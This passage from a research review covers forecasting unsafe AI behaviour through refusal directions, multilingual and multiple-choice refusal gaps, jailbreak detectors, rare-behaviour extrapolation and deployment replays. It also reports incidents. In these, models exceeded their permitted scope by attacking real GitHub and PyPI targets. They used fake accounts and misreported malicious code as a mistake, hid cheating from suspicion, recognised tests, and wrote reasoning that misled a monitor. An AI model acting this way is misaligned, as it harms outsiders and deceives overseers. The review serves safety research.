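In Gemma, languages with better separation also have more refusals, as the explanation predicts (a rank correlation of 1). In Llama the rank correlation is only 0.1, and Yoruba has the second-best separation but by far the fewest refusals. Wang and colleagues attribute this to harmful Yoruba requests forming a compact group that still isn't well separated from the harmless ones. The third model, Qwen2.5-7B, shows the same mismatch for Yoruba and has a rank correlation of 0.3. Someone who used separation to decide which languages needed more testing would have been badly misled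 about Yoruba in two of the three models.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and used a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. The model answered 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. This time, separation predicted refusal well, with a rank correlation of 0.9. Adding the English refusal direction cut the share answered to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

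Directions calculated from Bashkir and Tajik requests worked poorly. With the Bashkir direction removed, the model still refused 94% of the English requests. This isn't very surprising, because if a model rarely refuses requests in a language, the difference between its activity on harmful and harmless ones may have little to do with refusal. Similarly, in de Varda's arithmetic experiment, a circuit found using problems the model got wrong predicted poorly which problems it would solve.

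The similarity also depends on the layer. At layer 30, where Ivanova took the English direction, the Bashkir direction was unrelated to it. Bashkir matched English better around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik did around layers 20 to 25. Measuring only at layer 30 would have missed most of this similarity.

Some of these figures may overstate the danger. The requests were machine-translated, and some may have lost their harmful meaning. Ivanova checked them using Russian, Turkish and Persian rather than native knowledge of the three target languages. The automatic judge in both studies also counted any answer that wasn't a refusal, even a useless one.

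### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might fail to refuse a harmful request because it doesn't recognise the harm, or because it recognises the harm and answers anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) found that these cases can be distinguished by looking at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that cue the model to reply.

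When the models answered harmful requests, their activity at the end of the request resembled their activity on other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt it resembled their activity on harmless requests that they answered. Harmless requests that the models refused showed the reverse pattern. Activity at the end of the request therefore seems to represent mainly whether the request is harmful, while activity at the end of the prompt seems to represent mainly whether the model will refuse.

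To test this, the researchers asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Pushing the activity along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although doing so makes models refuse harmless requests. This is better evidence than the clusters alone, because a model that misjudged some requests could have produced similar clusters at the second position. *HARC* (2026) reports the same separation in five model families.

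Ifebi and colleagues found signs that models can recognise a harmful request in another language and still answer it. They trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that differed in only a few words. The probes had an AUC of at least 0.85 in languages such as Swahili, yet Qwen2.5-7B answered 96% of the harmful requests in Swahili and Aya Expanse 8B answered 95%. The researchers conclude that the models recognised the harm but that the signal didn't reach far enough along the refusal direction. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes were close to chance in the late layers, so the models may not have recognised the harm at all. However, a probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use, so the high AUC for Swahili doesn't prove that the models treated the requests as harmful.

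The forecast therefore depends on which pathway someone measures. If they saw that a model clearly represents Swahili requests as harmful, they would predict refusal and be wrong almost every time, but if they measured the refusal direction, they would be more likely to predict that the model would answer. A stronger harmfulness signal doesn't reliably go with a stronger refusal signal. Across languages, Ifebi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between the two in Qwen, but −0.68 in Llama and −0.79 in Aya.

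### The same question as an exam item

Changing a request's format, even in the same language, can keep it from activating the refusal direction. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B a standard safety test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked each question both with and without its answer options.

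Llama often refused the open-ended version of a question but almost never refused the multiple-choice version. The next table shows the similarity between Llama's activity at layer 11 and its refusal direction. The hazardous questions are those Llama refused in at least six of ten attempts in open-ended form.

| Input | Similarity to the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 0.03 |
| Hazardous questions, multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
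| The same questions, open-ended | 0.11–0.12 |
| Plainly harmful requests | 0.34 |

When the questions were written as multiple-choice items, they scored close to harmless requests along this direction. The main cause was the test's usual instruction about how to format the answer, rather than the options. Llama's probability of starting a refusal was about 0.5 with the options present, and adding the instruction lowered it to 0.05.

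Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing a letter competes with refusing. When they disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the letter, the probability of starting a refusal rose from less than 0.01 to 0.05, while disabling random heads changed little. This supports some competition, but the effect is small. Those heads are also in layers 24 to 31, so they can't explain why the refusal signal was already weak at layer 11. In Qwen, the difference between formats was much smaller, and disabling heads didn't bring refusal back.

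At least for Llama, the multiple-choice score measures what the model knows about hazardous subjects, and whether it answered a question correctly was unrelated to whether it would refuse the open-ended version.

### Predicting individual refusals

Most of these results compare averages over languages or formats, but there is some evidence about individual requests. Wang and colleagues found that the activity on harmful requests that the models answered lay between the harmful and harmless groups. When they shifted this activity towards that on refused requests, the models refused nearly all of the requests they had previously answered. In Epifantsev and colleagues' experiment, open-ended questions that Llama refused more often were closer to the refusal direction, but this pattern disappeared when the questions were multiple-choice.

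The first word of Llama's reply was also a strong sign of whether it was refusing. In that experiment, Llama began 99.5% of its refusals with "I", compared with 1.7% of its other answers. The refusal direction can be measured at the end of the prompt, only one token earlier, so it gives hardly more warning than letting the model start its reply.

Measuring harmfulness is more useful for catching requests the model should have refused but didn't. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the model's own harmfulness signal. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. The signal also stayed largely unchanged after fine-tuning that made models accept harmful requests. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* describes a detector that follows the signal from layer to layer. On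 jailbreak prompts, its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 98.4 out of 100, compared with 96.9 for the best separate guard model. These detectors estimate whether a request is harmful, not whether the model will refuse it.

### Refusal features depend on the data used to find them

Sparse autoencoders might give a more detailed account of refusal than a single direction, but only if they contain the right features. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained one on the activity of a small Qwen chat model as it read ordinary web text. The autoencoder could not rebuild the refusal direction from a few understandable features. Its feature most related to refusal was too general, and steering with it worked less well than steering with the direction itself. An autoencoder trained on chat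 data was better for both rebuilding the direction and steering. Web text presumably contains few examples of an assistant refusing a request, which would have given the first autoencoder little data from which to learn refusal features.

Methods that score new inputs by their autoencoder features, such as the energy score tested on jailbreak prompts, may not reflect a change in refusal if the autoencoder has no good feature for it. Joad and colleagues later used autoencoders trained on a chat model's activity and found a core set of features shared by many kinds of refusal, and others specific to one kind.

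Even a feature that predicts refusal on familiar requests may not do so on new ones. *Low resourced languages get jailbroken more* identifies a feature in Gemma 2 2B whose activity correlated with more refusals in English but fewer in Japanese. The English result is fairly weak (p = 0.014) for a feature picked from many, so it could partly be due to chance. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained on the residual stream outperformed autoencoder features on a related task, recognising whether a question can be answered. For now, features seem more useful for explaining refusals than for predicting them.

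### Refusal in another model or a finished product

A forecast for one model may not apply to another, even if both had the same training data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 models with 1 billion parameters the same safety training, then tested them on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For each pair of models, they correlated how often each prompt got past the two models' refusals. The correlation averaged 0.984 for models built from the same run of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training), 0.811 for separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 for runs on different data.

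The automatic judge mistook many refusals for answers, but human labels for four of the models also matched more closely for models from the same pretraining run than for models from different runs. Researchers would therefore have to re-examine the refusal mechanism in each newly pretrained model, even if only the random seed had changed.

In a finished product, a separate classifier may block a request instead of the model refusing it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A separate classifier blocked 17.4% of them, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The model's refusal direction could therefore have predicted at most about a quarter of these blocks and refusals.

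## Can unsafe behaviour be forecast before a model is released?

A developer about to release a model has to judge how it will respond to inputs that nobody has sent it yet. The developer can anticipate and test some of these, such as harmful requests in Korean, but others will come from situations nobody at the company has imagined.

### What each method needs

Methods for predicting behaviour on novel inputs become usable at different points in a model's life, and they need different things:

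| When | Examples | What they need | What they predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Persona vectors, trial runs on another model | The planned training data and a list of traits to check | Which of those traits will become stronger |
| After training, with familiar inputs only | Attention heads that track nesting, the Circuit Alignment Score | Many similar models with known behaviour, or labelled images from several domains | Which rule a model follows, or which model will do best |
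| Before release, with sample novel inputs | Overlap, loading, counterfactual simulation, the refusal direction | Examples of the novel inputs | Which formats or individual inputs the model will handle badly |
| During use | Anomaly scores, harmfulness detectors | A record of activity on familiar or labelled inputs, and each new input as it arrives | Whether an input is unusual or harmful |

Loading and counterfactual simulation also need the model's answer. They are useful when answers are hard to check or too numerous to read, but they can't give advance warning about a situation nobody has tried.

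Predictors that use only familiar inputs come closest to what a developer needs to forecast behaviour in unforeseen situations. But the evidence for them comes from small models and image classifiers. The bracket predictor also needed many similar models, which a company that trains a few large models a year doesn't have.

Developers can also write new inputs, or have another model write thousands of them. This widens the range of situations they can test, but someone still has to think of the kind of situation to include.

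### Rare behaviour and false alarms

Serious misbehaviour is usually rare, which makes even an accurate score hard to use. Suppose that 100 of a million inputs lead to unsafe behaviour, and that a score flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest:

correct flags = 0.90 × 100 = 90

false alarms = 0.05 × 999,900 ≈ 50,000

Fewer than one flag in 550 is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the score could flag only 90 of the 999,900 safe inputs, or about 0.009%.

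Most real scores are worse than this imaginary one, which would have an AUC of about 0.98 if its values followed bell curves. Counterfactual simulation has an average AUC of 0.86, and at that level, catching 90% of the unsafe inputs would mean flagging about 40% of the safe ones.

The total number of flags wouldn't show whether the model has any unsafe behaviour. A model with none would produce about 50,000 flags per million inputs, and the model in the example would produce about 50,085. That difference is smaller than the chance variation between samples, which is a couple of hundred flags.

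False alarms do less damage before release than during use, because they take up reviewers' time instead of interrupting users. A fast filter can also pass what it flags to a slower, more accurate one. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own tests and training, for cases where a model had got into outside systems. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as serious.

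Internet access leaves clear traces in a transcript, so the first scan had something definite to look for. A second filter also has to make different mistakes from the first. If both flag strange wording, for example, the second will confirm most of the first one's false alarms.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from many samples

Developers can also forecast rare behaviour without looking inside the model. A query may have a small chance of producing a harmful output even if that output never appears in testing, and researchers can calculate this chance from the model's next-token probabilities. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. It uses the highest elicitation probabilities among test queries to estimate how high they will be for the worst queries after release.

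The method first converts each probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

It then assumes that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Suppose one test query in 100 has a probability above 0.01% of producing the harmful output, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. Extending the line gives these forecasts:

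| Share of queries | Forecast probability of the harmful output |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | above 0.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | above 2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | above 5% |

A developer who had tested only a few thousand queries could therefore expect the worst query in a million to produce the harmful output about one time in 20.

The researchers tested forecasts of how often queries would exceed a risk threshold that no test query had reached. They mostly measured the probability of revealing keywords, which is higher than the probability of whole outputs. Their forecasts worked well in every setting they tried. A rival method that assumed a log-normal distribution moderately underestimated the highest probabilities, and as a result severely underestimated how often the behaviour would occur. The forecast therefore depends heavily on what researchers assume about queries riskier than any they have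 tested.

This method extrapolates from a few queries to many more of the same kind. It gives no information about kinds of queries missing from the test set, and someone has to specify the harmful output in advance.

### Replaying real traffic

OpenAI gets more realistic test inputs from its existing users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes the procedure:

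1. Take the opening parts of recent real conversations with a released model.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and estimate how common each kind is.
4. After release, measure the same behaviours in real traffic and compare them with the estimates.

Before releasing its model GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI recorded predictions for 20 types of undesirable behaviour, including lying about tool use. Few studies of internals have tested their predictions this strictly. Most measured the internals and the behaviour in the same experiment and then calculated a correlation.

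Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a similar simulation on more than 54,000 tasks taken from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

A sample of that size is good for comparing models on fairly common behaviour, but it can miss rare behaviour. If something never happens in 54,000 independent tasks, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 18,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or about 56 cases in a million tasks. The tasks also reflect what people asked earlier models to do, and people may ask a more capable model to do other things.

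### How developers use internals before release

Anthropic examines models' internals before release. Before its own staff began using Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model it announced in April 2026, Anthropic carried out an alignment assessment, which examines whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the results, describes an early version that accidentally saw the answer to a question it was supposed to work out. The model submitted the leaked answer but widened its margin of error to look less suspicious. Features associated with rationalising theft and avoiding suspicion were active at the time.

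These features are evidence about why an early version cheated on one occasion, but they don't forecast when the final version would cheat. Anthropic did not see this behaviour in the final version, and was fairly confident that the early version was trying to complete its task by unwanted means rather than pursuing a hidden goal.

Evidence from a model's internals is a small part of the case that the model is safe. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the alignment assessment is one of four arguments that Anthropic would probably have noticed severe misalignment across most situations. The others concern experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and the training the models received. Anthropic treats misalignment that appears only in certain contexts separately, and acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Most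 unsafe behaviour on novel inputs is of this context-dependent kind.

Behavioural forecasts are less reliable when a model can recognise tests, because it may behave differently in a test than in real use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test.

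OpenAI lists the same problem as a limitation of its tests of Astra, and reports that misbehaviour is harder to detect through monitoring in Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. In a passage quoted by Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if Astra secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, so it relies partly on detecting misbehaviour that its forecasts miss.

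### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found serious misbehaviour that earlier tests had not predicted. It had given several models a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with access to the real internet and without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

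In the worst case, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts that it then inferred that the target might get software from the code-sharing site GitHub, and found a project there whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to press for approval. When an outside developer pointed this out, Mythos 5 called the malicious code an honest mistake and tried to add it again. The maintainer never approved the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

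Before release, Anthropic judged Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's and noted that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. This assessment correctly identified the type of risk but gave little indication of its size. After the incident, AISI and Anthropic each built simulated exercises that tempted models to attack outsiders. The table shows how often four Claude models delivered malicious code to an outside target in AISI's test, and how often they took at least one severely harmful action in Anthropic's.

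| Model | AISI's test | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Anthropic's rates are higher partly because it counted more kinds of action, such as faking an identity, and because its automated tester tried to provoke misbehaviour. AISI's figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since most of that model's runs reached the text length limit before the exercise ended. Even so, Mythos 5 was far more dangerous than Opus 4.8 in both tests. Two models can behave about equally well across a broad set of tests and still differ greatly in one unusual situation.

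### What the replays showed

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed AISI's worst case without internet access. When a model's record of its work on a long task grows too long, the model continues from a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the attack.

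With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the summary also explicitly told it not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

Five other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often continued attacks that they described as harmful when asked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

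Anyone forecasting Mythos 5's behaviour from its answers would have expected restraint. This mismatch between answers and actions resembles that of models that seemed to recognise harmful requests in Swahili but complied anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good behaviour may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they lacked the information about training to check this. They relied on the model's written reasoning and answers. A study of its internals could test part of the explanation by locating what makes the model object to an attack when asked, then measuring whether this is also active while it works on the task.

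These replays started when the attack was already under way, so they mainly show whether a model will stop. Anthropic's replays of another incident suggest that stopping is harder than not starting. A reminder to stay within the task's scope made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time if it came right before the next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier. AISI's test of simulated exercises is better evidence about whether models start such attacks, because each run began with failed attempts at the permitted task.

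According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped newer models do better, while AISI can't rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of AISI's simulated exercises, but newer Claude models raised it much more often. The low rates of unsafe behaviour for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

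### Did any earlier measurement point to the attack?

In a separate incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, during an exercise that was supposed to have no internet access. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real. Anthropic examined the incident using a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions. Of 234 actions where the model described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, 44 (19%) had a description from the tool indicating that it was real.

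This might mean that the model had doubts it didn't express, but the tool can produce false descriptions. Anthropic considers the result inconclusive and places more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions. To interpret the 19%, we would also need to know how often the tool produces such descriptions when the environment is simulated.

Better evidence from a model's internals would be useful here because Mythos 5's written reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor, another language model that reviews transcripts afterwards. In the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions.

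Anthropic's records may already have contained the clearest warning. The PyPI attack happened during a type of evaluation that the company regularly runs before release, but Anthropic discovered it only in a later scan of about 141,000 transcripts. It disclosed the attack on July 30, two days after AISI detected its own incident.

The training data contained a second sign. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found these episodes by searching for them after the incidents, when it knew what to look for.

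A test for this sort of biased reasoning might not have singled out Mythos 5. Anthropic later built one that scores models from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, slightly better than Opus 4.8, although it was about twice as likely as Opus 4.8 to cause severe harm in the simulated hacking exercise. Measuring the underlying trait can therefore rank models differently from testing the behaviour itself.

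Anthropic says its pre-release testing did not lead it to expect misalignment this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that gave conflicting signs about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has since added such an exercise and expects that other gaps in its testing remain.

A method based on internals would have had the same gap. For example, the refusal direction measured on ordinary requests doesn't show whether a model will still hold back many hours into an impossible exercise. Someone would have to build that exercise before measuring the direction during it, and simply running the exercise on Mythos 5 would have revealed the problem. Internals could add more for newer models that recognise the exercise as a test, because their good behaviour in it may not carry over to real use.
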